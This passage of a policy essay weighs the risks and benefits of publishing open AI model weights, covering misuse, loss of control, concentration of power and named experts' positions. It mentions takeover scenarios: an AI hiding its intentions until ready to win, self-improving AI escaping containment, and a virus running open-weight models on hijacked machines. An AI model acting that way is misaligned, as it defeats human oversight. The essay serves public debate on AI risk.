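Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, so the annual loss would be between $100 billion and $1 trillion. To offset that loss, open weights would have to raise world output by roughly 0.1 to 1 per cent compared with offering the same models as closed services. He doubts that they would. If he is right, and if misuse were the only danger, the expected harm from the marginal risk of release would exceed the expected benefits.

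He nevertheless thinks that release at this level of capability would probably do more good than harm, because he is more worried about AI takeover. He puts the chance of takeover at roughly 30 per cent, and the expected share of humanity that AI will kill, through takeover or otherwise, at perhaps 20 per cent. With 8 billion people alive, the second figure means 1.6 billion expected deaths. A hundred thousand deaths is one part in 16,000 of that total, so on his figures each year of open weights would save lives on balance if it reduced those later deaths by more than that fraction. Someone who expected a hundredth as many deaths from AI would need a reduction of more than one part in 160.

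With a threshold as low as one part in 16,000, the conclusion depends almost entirely on whether open weights reduce the risk of takeover at all. Greenblatt thinks they do, because they let researchers outside the companies retrain and examine the models and let the public see what AI can do. He accepts that outsiders could also use the weights to make AI more powerful. One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open-weight models of the time and worked mostly with small ones, which will take longer to become dangerous in biology. If so, developers could release only small models and still preserve most of the benefit to research.

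Greenblatt is more cautious in practice than in his calculations. He does not campaign for release, because it would trade many lives for an uncertain benefit, and he would consider it aggressive for a company to release such a model on its own authority. But he also advises people who fear takeover not to campaign against release. He wants companies that publish weights to filter out virology data and support compulsory DNA screening. He expects to oppose release once models can speed up AI research by about half or can copy themselves and survive without human help. He would also have much less reason to favour open weights if outside safety researchers had better access to closed models.

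### Who gains more from wide access

In biology, the main argument for wide access is that far more people work on preventing epidemics than on causing them, so most of the help from a freely available model would go to defenders. Defenders do outnumber attackers, but they have to do much more with the help. A vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and accepted by millions of people, while an attacker may need to succeed only once. Most biological defenders also work for universities, companies or public agencies that a developer could vet and give access to a closed model, so they would lose less than an anonymous attacker if the weights stayed private.

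Some of the strongest biological defences do not depend on who has the model. When TIME reported on the institute's study in July 2025, companies that make genetic material to order were not legally required to check what customers ordered. GovAI recommends compulsory screening because it creates a physical obstacle. Screening would lower the risk whether or not developers publish weights. It would also make publication less dangerous, because an attacker with an unrestricted model would still have to get an order past the screeners.

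Defenders are better placed in cybersecurity, where they can distribute a patch for a software flaw in hours. But the patch protects only people who install it, and many do not. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, those who predicted the highest losses from cybercrime argued that AI favours attackers because old systems and human habits are hard to fix. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses in 2025, about double the 2022 figure. The median expert in the survey expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progressed slowly and $70 billion if it progressed rapidly.

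These forecasts compare speeds of progress and do not isolate the effect of open weights. Many respondents also expected much of the growth to come from deception, such as faked voices and videos and messages tailored to each victim. Older open-weight models can already support such crimes, so withholding the newest weights would do little to prevent them, though it could still hinder attacks on well-defended networks.

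The likely attackers also differ between cyber and biology. Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm in cyber to come from advanced groups that use AI to run more operations at once. Such groups can often get a withheld model or a substitute. In biology, the main concern is people with little skill and no organisation behind them. A release could therefore add more risk in biology than in cyber.

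A model that is strong at finding software flaws and weak at virology is therefore the most attractive kind to publish. The gpt-oss experiment suggests that developers cannot yet make one just by halving the biology data.

### Why a large misuse figure may barely move P(doom)

An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would kill about one person in 80,000 worldwide. Forecasts of such epidemics therefore affect P(doom) only because a small share of these epidemics might become far worse.

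Suppose that AI raised the annual probability of such an epidemic from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent, as the median expert predicted in the 2025 study, and that it then stayed there for 75 years. The chance of at least one epidemic would rise from about 20 to 68 per cent, and the expected number would rise by 0.9. If one in a thousand of these epidemics led to an existential catastrophe, P(doom) would rise by about 0.09 percentage points, and if one in a hundred did, it would rise by 0.9 points. Publishing weights would be responsible for only part of either increase.

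People disagree widely about that share. Righetti notes that forecasters, especially the subject experts, think human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths are much less likely than the history of natural epidemics would suggest, perhaps because such a virus is very hard to design. Older estimates from the existential-risk field are more alarming. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* cites an informal 2008 survey, now mainly of historical interest, that put the chance of an engineered pandemic killing more than a billion people by 2100 at 10 per cent and the chance of one causing extinction at 2 per cent. It also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 3 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic within a hundred years. On Ord's estimate, an open-weights policy that raised this risk by a tenth would add 0.3 percentage points to P(doom).

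Some forecasters on the institute's 2026 panel doubted that an AI catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, because they expected smaller disasters to push governments into protective measures first. This argument is weaker for models with open weights, because nobody could recall them after a smaller disaster. Governments could still tighten DNA screening and prepare vaccines, which would limit the harm people could do with the remaining copies.

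A very small change in the risk of extinction can still matter to a decision about release. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, argue that reducing the risk of extinction from biological weapons, even if that risk is low, may be worth more than reducing the risk of less severe biological events, because extinction would prevent all future generations from existing. Someone who shares that view could oppose releasing a model's weights because of an added risk too small to change their rounded P(doom).

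## How release could change the risk of losing control or concentrating power

Arguments about misuse mainly concern how much releasing a model's weights adds to the danger. For the risk that humans lose control of AI, or that a few people use it to dominate the rest, people disagree about whether a release increases or reduces the danger. Published weights let independent researchers look for a model's faults, but they also let careless people run it without precautions. They reduce the leading companies' control over the technology, but hostile governments can download them too.

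In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separates the control problem, which is how to build very advanced AI that does what its designers intend, from the political problem. The political problem is how to get the people and institutions empowered by such AI to use it for the common good. Openness could affect both by speeding up development, narrowing the gap between competitors and involving more outsiders. Bostrom was writing about published code and research, not weights. Someone who downloads weights gets a working model but not the method for making a better one. Releasing weights should therefore help rivals reach the frontier less than publishing research does, but spread the capabilities of existing models more.

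### Speed and competition

Faster progress leaves less time to work out how to control AI. Bostrom expects safety researchers to publish most of their work whatever companies do, so extra openness would speed up other AI research more than theirs. But he considers this effect weak, because a little more openness would not change the overall pace much. Some people would welcome faster progress because almost 1 per cent of the population dies each year, and people alive today would be more likely to benefit from superintelligence if it came sooner. Superintelligence might also prevent other disasters, such as nuclear war.

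Open weights could instead slow the development of frontier models by taking customers from the companies that fund it. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* (2026) reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90 per cent when it moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools to Chinese open-weight models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes a critic's claim that such models will eliminate investment in frontier models, arguing that customers will keep paying for the best models if they are much better.

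Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, says in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but about 4 per cent of the money. Nobody knows how much of that work customers would otherwise have bought from a closed company. If open models reduce investment in the leading laboratories, anyone who expects those laboratories to lose control of their systems would count that as a benefit of open weights.

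Bostrom worries more that openness would leave the leading developer little room to be careful. A system might need six months of safety work after it is otherwise finished, or run a hundred times slower with safety measures. A developer with a long lead can accept that, but one with rivals close behind may have to skip these precautions or let a less careful team get there first. The more teams are near the frontier, the more likely it is that one will go ahead without waiting. If each team had a 95 per cent chance of waiting, independently of the others, the chance that all would wait would be 86 per cent for three teams and 36 per cent for twenty.

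The best open-weight models are only months behind the leading models, so a leading company that paused for six months could lose most of its lead. Much of the pressure not to pause would remain if Moonshot and DeepSeek kept their weights private, since their models would be just as close. Publishing the weights adds to that pressure by giving other teams a strong model to train further, though they still need the computing power to improve on it.

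Openness could also make competition between AI developers less intense. Bostrom suggests that developers have less reason to put speed before safety if they expect to share in the benefits even if they lose the race. But a company that can stop publishing whenever it likes gives its rivals no firm assurance that they will share in those benefits.

### Copies that nobody can correct

If a developer publishes a model's weights and then discovers that the model pursues unintended aims, the developer can correct only its own copy. Everyone else running the model has to hear about the fault and act on it. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (2026), an essay by a writer who broadly supports open source, argues that there is no plan for loss of control in open-weight models. Anthropic's precautions, however good, protect only Anthropic's own systems.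 An earlier essay in the same series, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”* (2025), predicts that some people will deliberately give up control of their AI agents.

Copies might also spread without anyone's help. Clark reports in the newsletter *Import AI 467* (2026) that researchers have built a prototype computer virus that runs open-weight models on the machines it infects. Copies on hijacked computers would add less to the risk of takeover if an AI is most likely to gain power from inside a government or a large company, where people have already given it access and authority.

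Özcan and colleagues point out that each developer decides alone whether to release its model. If ten developers have similar models and judge the danger differently, the most optimistic developer determines whether the public gets access to one of these models.

Some people hope that many AIs in different hands would keep each other in check, so that no single failure of control would be disastrous. Bostrom doubts this, because competition among humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once lived alongside them. AIs built from the same template may also share a flaw. That concern is stronger for released weights than for published research, because many systems would be direct copies or adaptations of a few models. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026), developers who want to run a model themselves increasingly start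 with DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen.

### Outside research and scrutiny

Outsiders who can study a model to make it safer can also study it to make it more capable, so openness might speed up both kinds of work. Bostrom gives two reasons why safety might gain more. First, developers get plenty of feedback on what their system can do but much less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety, and outside critics are more useful there. Second, safety benefits everyone, so outsiders may devote more of their effort to it than a company would. The second reason reverses for an unusually conscientious developer, because the outsiders joining its work would be less careful than it is. Bostrom notes that most developers will believe they are unusually conscientious whether or not they are.

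Researchers who use a closed model through its developer's service generally see only its answers. With the weights, they can record the numbers inside the model as it runs, change them and observe the effect, or retrain the model to see whether an unwanted behaviour returns. Open-weight models have therefore been important for interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations.

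Nobody seems to have published a count of how much safety research uses large open-weight models, so it is hard to check the claim by one of Ryan Greenblatt's readers that researchers have barely used them. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds open models, lists the releases he considers most important for research. The list includes the Llama and Qwen families, and projects such as Pythia and OLMo that also publish their data and code, but no DeepSeek, Kimi or GLM model. It covers AI research in general and mostly names whole families, so it doesn't show how often people use the large versions. Still, it fits the reader's claim better than the idea that safety research depends on the most capable open weights.

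Small models may be enough to develop a method, but they are a poor test of whether it works on systems that can plan and deceive, the kind people fear losing control of. If researchers begin to use large models more, the benefit of releasing them will grow.

Bostrom would let outside experts work on a developer's safety problems and oversee its plans without the developer publishing everything. Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, extensive access for a November 2026 study of how quickly the company was improving its models. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) reports complaints that the study lacked rigour, largely because Anthropic had removed data and other information from the public version. A company that has published its weights cannot limit what critics report about the model by removing information. But METR was studying research inside the company,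 which published weights would not have revealed.

Open weights also let the public find out early what AI can do. Some people hope open models will cause problems small enough to survive but alarming enough to make governments act, though these models may be too far behind the most advanced ones to give much warning. Bostrom agrees that early knowledge helps societies prepare, but a company can report its models' capabilities and its plans without publishing the weights. He also cites a simple model in which competitors who know more about each other's capabilities race harder, making it less likely that anyone solves the control problem.

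### Whether the danger lies at the closed frontier

Most of these effects matter little if the AI that escapes control comes from a closed laboratory. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026), a LessWrong user who works for a company that serves open-weight models, thinks it will. The post identifies the main danger as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI until nobody can contain the result. It argues that open-weight models are not intelligent enough to do this and cannot work alone for long enough, and that laboratories behind the frontier lack the computing power to use them for it. According to the post, the leading companies' internal systems are far ahead, and their lead is probably growing. On this view, the urgent measure is a law that stops frontier development, and that does not require banning open weights.

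METR's study supports part of this argument. METR found that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Hyperdimensional, some sceptics replied that the company's spending on computing power had grown even faster. That weakens the claim that AI is speeding up its own development, but it supports danielms's point that smaller laboratories can't keep up. In *AI #194* (2026), thezvi reports that Paul Christiano responded to the study by warning of a material risk of AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. If he is right about the timing, open-weight models have little time to catch up before then.

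Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) also considers a more hopeful case, in which the leading companies learn to control their AI but open-weight models remain dangerous. The companies' systems would then have about six months to warn people and prepare a defence. Nobody currently knows how to make AI reliably share human goals, so open-weight developers would not be making an otherwise safe situation dangerous.

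How much protection a lead gives depends on the pace of progress. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027"* includes an exchange on this with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. He argued, though not confidently, that once AI was improving itself rapidly, a year's lead would make open-weight models irrelevant, because the more advanced systems would find and stop anyone who used the older ones for an attack. The writer asked why a model that could threaten humanity in 2028 should be harmless in the public's hands in 2029.

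In *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, the same writer says such a defence would require governments to monitor people who run capable models all over the world. Few leaders in AI openly support surveillance on that scale. Countries would also need to cooperate, which takes time, but models are already beginning to help with biological weapons, and no superintelligent police force exists to stop the people who use them.

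Safeguards at closed companies do not fill this gap, because they do not apply to anyone else's model. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), argues that no law can let everyone publish any open model they like and also deal with catastrophic risk. Krikorian draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He says a company can cut off only its own customers, while two million open models are already available on Hugging Face and many of the strongest come from developers outside the US government's reach. This is a good reason to doubt that the US could withdraw existing capabilities from the public, but it does not show that publishing a more capable model would be harmless.

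Stopping frontier development would also remove the lead that danielms's argument depends on. If the closed companies stopped and developers of open-weight models did not, their models could catch up within months. A law of this kind would therefore have to cover any developer that reached the same level, including those that publish weights. A pause might reduce the risk of losing control inside the leading laboratories but lengthen the period in which people could misuse weaker models without better AI available to defend against that misuse.

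### A delay before publication

If closed models' lead is what makes open weights tolerable, a government could try to preserve it. One proposal is modelled on a cybersecurity practice in which someone who finds a software flaw often gives its maker time to fix it before telling the public. Once open-weight models seemed likely to match or overtake closed ones, a developer would have to offer its model as a service for a period before publishing the weights, so that others could use it to strengthen their defences. The law would fix the length of this period so that red tape or special interests could not prolong it.

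A supporter of this idea might want open weights to trail the frontier by a year or two. Most recent measurements put the gap at only months, and Raschka placed Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind in December 2026. A developer whose model was four months behind would have to wait another eight months to release it with a one-year gap, and by then many users would want something newer.

In early December 2026 the US government and eight technology companies called for a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, after advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. In *AI #197* (2026), thezvi treats the news as a reminder that AI will gain abilities nobody planned for, some of which could have terrifying consequences if American closed models lacked a large lead. A three-month lead would not give most organisations enough time to replace their encryption.

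Delaying release does less to prevent loss of control than to prevent misuse, because testers may miss a fault that appears only after people retrain the model or give it more authority. A fixed delay would also end whether or not testers had found such a fault.

The Manhattan Institute proposes giving American laboratories protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, the laboratories would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute acknowledges that few models would be both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish.

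American rules of either kind would not cover Chinese developers. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that these developers make most of the capable open-weight models. Beijing may eventually set its own limits. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a July speech that year but also warned about the pace of AI.

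Bostrom discusses the reverse order, in which a developer is open now and becomes secretive when AI grows dangerous. Early publications would do little to narrow the gap between competitors in the final race, since their contents would have spread by then anyway. But people who favour openness because they fear a monopoly would gain little, as the developer would stop publishing just when a monopoly became possible.

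### Concentration of power

Someone who expects AI to always obey its operators can still expect a catastrophe. Rulers have had to rely on soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. If AI did their work, a small group could govern without anyone else's cooperation and use surveillance to find opponents before they organised. Such a regime might never fall, which is why some people count it as an existential catastrophe. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, described an AI safety field already divided over openness, in which many people feared concentrating the power to create general AI and choose its values.

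Open weights give people an alternative to the leading companies. The Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* (2026) argues that they stop a single government from switching off another country's AI overnight. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* (2026) argues that, within a country, a range of open models would make it harder for the government to interfere with access to information.

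Bostrom agrees that openness generally makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise AI, but sees an exception. In a simple model, building advanced AI requires *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate *r* per year. The chance that *n* researchers who share their work find all *k* within *y* years is (1 − e^(−*rny*))^*k*. If *ry* is 0.1, a lone researcher has about a 10 per cent chance of finding each idea and a team of ten has about 63 per cent. When AI requires three ideas and everyone works in secret, the team is about 290 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If two of the ideas are public, the team is only about 6.6 times as likely to succeed. Openness therefore helps small groups most when only a final insight is missing and computing power is plentiful. When computing power is the main limit, as danielms thinks it is for recursive self-improvement,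 influence will tend to go to those who already have wealth and political power.

If open-weight models are too far behind the frontier to cause a takeover, they may also be too weak to stop a company or government with much better AI from seizing power. They offer more protection against gradual concentration of power, such as an economy coming to depend on two or three suppliers, because a model that is several months old is often an adequate substitute.

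Releasing weights can disperse power within a country, but it also gives foreign governments access to the models. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* describes open models as one of the few checks on frontier companies, but says that China, Russia and other authoritarian states already use models such as DeepSeek and Kimi for surveillance and control. North Korea or Iran may never train a frontier model, but either could combine an open-weight one with its existing military and hacking skills.

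How much an American release would help these governments depends on what they can already download. Krikorian thinks the country whose AI spreads most widely may shape the technology's future, and Hedlin wants the US to develop safer open-weight models so that it does not leave the field to China. If an American model is no better than the Chinese ones already available, withholding it gives up American influence and denies rivals little. But publishing the weights of the best closed model would give every rival government several months of progress at once.

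Bostrom sees a further drawback to dispersing power. He calls a world with a single decision-making body at the highest level a "singleton". That body could be a dictatorship or a democratic world government, and openness makes either less likely. Without a singleton, many independent groups would hold powerful technology, and if some future weapon were much easier to use than to defend against, one of them would probably use it eventually. Competition might also lead companies to create enormous numbers of digital minds and work them as hard as possible, with no authority able to protect their welfare.

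For these reasons Bostrom tentatively concludes that the political effects of a closer race would, on balance, increase existential risk. This depends partly on who would otherwise end up in charge. Someone who thinks the likely winner would be a dictator or an unaccountable company can accept his analysis and still prefer a closer race. Bostrom finds the case for a closer race more plausible if the aim is to benefit people now alive. Closer competition makes them more likely to get a share of an immensely rich future, and even a small share would be worth far more to them than nothing.

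## What people with high and low estimates say about open weights

Bostrom weighed these effects in 2017 without stating a P(doom), but many people who now argue publicly about open weights have stated one. The latest median estimate among AI researchers is 10 per cent. Among the people in this debate whose estimates are at least that high, some want powerful models kept closed, some are neutral, and some support release. Those at about 1 per cent or less mostly favour release.

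These people are on record because they are prominent. They are not a representative sample, so nobody can infer from their statements how P(doom) correlates with support for release. Their reasons are more informative, and several have little to do with their risk estimates.

### Who holds which position

Geoffrey Hinton is the best-known person with both a high estimate and a record of opposing open weights. Tech Monitor's *Open source LLMs could make artificial intelligence more dangerous* reports that he said in May 2023 that openness would let more "crazies" do crazy things with AI. He thought it might work out better if a few big companies, preferably in several countries, developed the technology alongside ways to control it. The Logic reported that he called for a ban on open-source models and compared publishing big ones to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, the American electronics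 chain. By August 2026 he had given up on a ban. Cadena 3's *Expertos en IA debaten la regulación* reports that he told a conference in Las Vegas he had opposed open weights because they let people retrain an expensive model for things like cyberattacks, but that this fight was lost.

Most of these reasons concern misuse, while Hinton's usual figure of 10 to 20 per cent concerns AI acting against people. Sources differ on what this figure measures. In April 2025, CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* gave it as the chance that AI eventually takes control. Egan (2026), in *Godfather of AI*, gave it as the chance that AI eventually wipes out humanity, a narrower outcome because an AI in control might leave people alive.

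Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects everyone to die if anyone builds superhuman AI under conditions like today's. In a 2023 essay for TIME, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. That halt would stop both closed and open frontier models, so he has little need for a separate position on releasing weights.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, objects to open weights in particular. He holds that sufficiently advanced open-weight models are unsafe and that no technique can fix this, since anyone can remove the safeguards. He admits that models can be more advanced than he expected before they become dangerous. Contrary to the usual argument about freedom, he thinks releasing the weights of dangerous models would leave people less free, because governments would resort to monitoring everyone who might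 run a copy. For safety research, he would rather give selected researchers full access to a model without releasing it publicly.

Other people with high estimates support open weights because they fear dependence on a few companies. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote on X in May 2024 that nobody should rush into superintelligence, and that open models running on consumer hardware are a hedge against a future in which a few central servers control most human thought. Lina Khan argued in a July 2024 speech that open-weight models could free start-ups from the whims of closed developers and cloud companies. Elon Musk's AI company has published the weights of earlier Grok models, but he also backed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on large-model safety that many open-model developers opposed.

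At the low end, Marc Andreessen wrote in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that open-source AI should be free to spread and compete. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1 per cent in *AI Is Easy to Control*, also from 2023. They argued that developers can inspect and adjust every part of an AI's network, which nobody can do with a human brain. This argument also applies to closed models, because their developers have the same access. Belrose worked at EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its models.

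People can also want restrictions for national security reasons without giving any probability of extinction. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology from China. *Frontier open-source and open-weight LLMs should be heavily regulated* (Lanzos, 2026) lists OpenAI as having supported a ban on access to certain Chinese models, although the company later signed the industry's letter in defence of open weights. Dave Kasten, whom thezvi quotes, expects the American security establishment to step in once private individuals could pose threats on the scale of a nation state, a prediction that someone with a P(doom) of zero could share.

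| Person | Estimate | Outcome and period | Position on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20%, 2025 | AI takes control from humans, "eventually" | Opposed them; says that fight is lost (Cadena 3, August 2026) |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | No number in his 2023 essay; calls it the most likely result | Everyone dies if people build superhuman AI under present conditions; no period | Halt all large training runs, open or closed (TIME essay, 2023) |
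| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70%, undated | Not specified | Unsafe for sufficiently advanced models (thezvi, 2026) |
| Dario Amodei | 25%, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly"; no period | No ban; compulsory tests for capable models, open and closed (Anthropic statement, July 2026) |
| Scott Alexander | 20%, 2026 | The first AIs that people could not stop want to eliminate humanity; no fixed date | Neutral (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026) |
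| Lina Khan | 15%, 2023 | Not specified | In favour, to protect competition (speech, July 2024) |
| Elon Musk | 10–20%, 2024 | AI ends humanity; no period | Company publishes earlier models; he backed the industry letter (thezvi, 2026) |
| Vitalik Buterin | About 10%, 2023 | Not specified | In favour for models on consumer hardware (post on X, May 2024) |
| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01%, 2024 | AI wipes out humanity; no period | In favour (Senate statement and post on X, 2023) |
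| Marc Andreessen | Zero | AI kills humanity; no period | In favour (essay, 2023) |
| Josh Hawley | None in the bill | None | Ban imports of Chinese AI (Senate bill, January 2025) |

Nobody in the table both gives a low estimate and supports restricting open weights. That may only be because people who worry about China or crime, and seldom think about extinction, have no reason to publish a P(doom).

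Other well-known participants give no number when they discuss openness. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig told Transformer, in *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, that the models of the time probably posed little risk but future ones might. At the Las Vegas conference, the computer scientist Andrew Ng said he wanted no gatekeepers and warned that AI could stagnate as mobile operating systems have under Apple and Google. Fei-Fei Li objected there to both "doomerism" and utopian talk, and wanted different degrees of openness for different cases. She pointed out that in nuclear physics, scientists publish their papers but governments regulate uranium.

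### Scott Alexander: let misuse give the warning

In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines a point of no return, after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20 per cent chance that the first AIs to pass it will want to do so, and calls this his P(doom). If they don't, he sees a 30 per cent chance that something else permanently curtails humanity's potential, such as a regime with abhorrent values or a catastrophic bioweapon on the way to superintelligence. If doom is defined to include these other permanent losses, his estimate comes to 44 per cent (20 per cent plus 30 per cent of the remaining 80).

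He is nevertheless neutral about open weights. He expects governments to ban them eventually, so he focuses on whether people who worry about AI should spend effort on getting a ban sooner. In his August 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, he argues that the public strongly resists precautions against a disaster that hasn't happened, but demands drastic measures as soon as one has. Campaigning for early action therefore uses up a great deal of goodwill, and he thinks it is worthwhile only if the first warning would come too late.

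He thinks takeover by a superintelligent AI meets this test because such an AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to win, and learning to control it might take years. He thinks criminal use of open weights fails the test. Hackers might do billions of dollars of damage, but he expects governments would act long before the internet collapsed. He finds bioterrorism scarier, but the median death toll among the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero, and he expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He expects that two deaths from an AI-assisted anthrax mailing would be enough to make a government panic and ban everything.

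Alexander thinks the strongest counterargument is that attacks are rare and AI is improving fast, so there may be no attempt between the time AI makes attacks slightly more dangerous and the time it makes them enormously more dangerous. To illustrate with invented numbers, if that interval lasted a year and terrorists made one serious attempt every two years on average, there would be a 61 per cent chance of no attempt and so no warning. With four attempts a year, the chance would be 2 per cent. Alexander replies that AI would make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would get people's attention.

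His case also relies on a political prediction, and people interpret the evidence differently. Alexander cites the Hugging Face attack, along with 9/11 and Covid-19, as a case where people reacted strongly after the event. The response to the same attack suggests to thezvi that nobody will act seriously until something catastrophic happens or people get hurt. Hinton similarly likens the attack to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*, and says that AI's Chernobyl is still to come and may make people take the danger seriously.

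Alexander gives only a 50 per cent chance that, before the point of no return, an AI disaster or near-disaster will frighten people as much as 9/11 did. A ban on open weights might need a smaller shock than that, so his two views are compatible. But much of his neutrality depends on governments reacting to small disasters.

He sees little to gain from an early ban on open weights compared with other uses of political effort. He thinks P(doom) would be 20 percentage points lower if the leading company had an excellent, well-resourced safety team rather than a mediocre, neglected one. He also supports, nervously, campaigns for an agreed pause in frontier development. He values open weights because they let people own their AI outright, which he thinks could make the difference between being "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs".

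In 2016 he and others objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open. He expected advanced AI to be a set of algorithms that could leak, letting anyone who obtained them run a frontier laboratory. Since then it has become clear that improving a model takes enormous computing power, and he worries less about people who can use a model but can't build a better one. His position changed because he now sees the effects of release differently, and he doesn't attribute the change to a lower estimate of catastrophe.

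### Dario Amodei: test capable models, open or closed

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in September 2025 that he saw a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". He did not specify an outcome or a period, so the phrase could cover extinction, a lasting dictatorship or a disaster that humanity survives.

He explained his position on weights in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July 2026. His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. This danger does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights. The worst model might be one that a laboratory trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security ministry.

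His second concern is misuse and faulty alignment. He accepts that open weights may be riskier than closed ones in this respect, but he thinks banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to reduce that risk, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

If Amodei's 25 per cent mostly reflects his main fear, publishing weights would leave most of it unchanged. He has not said how he divides the figure between the two dangers. He proposes three measures, and each fits one or both of them:

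- **Chips.** The US should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. He argues that China cannot build stronger models than America's without American chips. Fewer powerful models would then appear beyond the reach of US law.
- **Distillation.** This means training a model on another model's outputs, which takes far less computing power than training from scratch. Amodei wants governments to deter it on an industrial scale, because it can bring Chinese developers within months of the American frontier.
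- **Testing.** Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should undergo compulsory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt under industry proposals that he welcomes.

He wants the tests to settle whether open models are more dangerous, and he mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training methods that might make them safer. He says China would have to take part for the tests to work, and he thinks it might, since preventing biological weapons is also in its interest.

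Amodei does not say what should happen to a model that fails the test. The developer of a closed model could add filters and try again, but that would not work for downloaded copies, so a developer might be unable to publish an open-weight model that failed. Alexander similarly noticed that Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Amodei can, without contradiction, oppose a ban on open weights as a category and support rules that would keep the weights of the most capable models off the internet.

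### Yann LeCun: the danger is control by a few

LeCun's low estimate and his support for releasing model weights rest on separate arguments. He gave part of his argument for the low estimate in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article written with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that the urge to dominate evolved in social animals and does not come with intelligence, so a machine would have it only if someone built it in.

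LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a design for a capable AI system that would use a model of the world to predict the results of its possible actions, then choose the actions that best meet its objectives. The designers would fix some of these objectives permanently, and in later talks LeCun presented such built-in objectives as guardrails. He does not expect today's language models to reach human-level intelligence just by getting larger, so he thinks people will have time to get the design right.

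Carlsmith's argument is a reply to the first point, because an AI with no urge to dominate could still seek power as a means to some other goal. Even if careful designers can keep control of their own systems, releasing the weights lets other people retrain copies to remove the guardrails, and those copies might still be dangerous.

He argues for openness because he expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants. In an October 2023 post on X addressed to the physicist Max Tegmark, he accused the heads of closed laboratories of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. He called that outcome a catastrophe for democracy and cultural diversity. He would rather have open systems that many people help build, as they do with Wikipedia. In a September 2023 statement to the US Senate's intelligence committee, he also said that open release would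 spread the economic benefits and let more people find faults.

LeCun has said in interviews that society will use better AI to stop criminals' AI, much as it uses police to stop crime. Whether this works depends on the balance between attack and defence, which differs between software and biology.

LeCun's estimate of below 0.01 per cent is for humanity being wiped out. It evidently leaves out control by a few companies, although that would count as an existential catastrophe if it were permanent. Someone with a P(doom) of 50 per cent could accept his whole argument for openness, and Buterin, whose estimate is 10 per cent, accepts much of it. LeCun and Amodei both fear concentrated power, but LeCun is worried about American companies and Amodei about authoritarian states.

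When LeCun made these arguments he worked for Meta, which was publishing its models' weights at the time. He has since left.

### The dispute of July 2026

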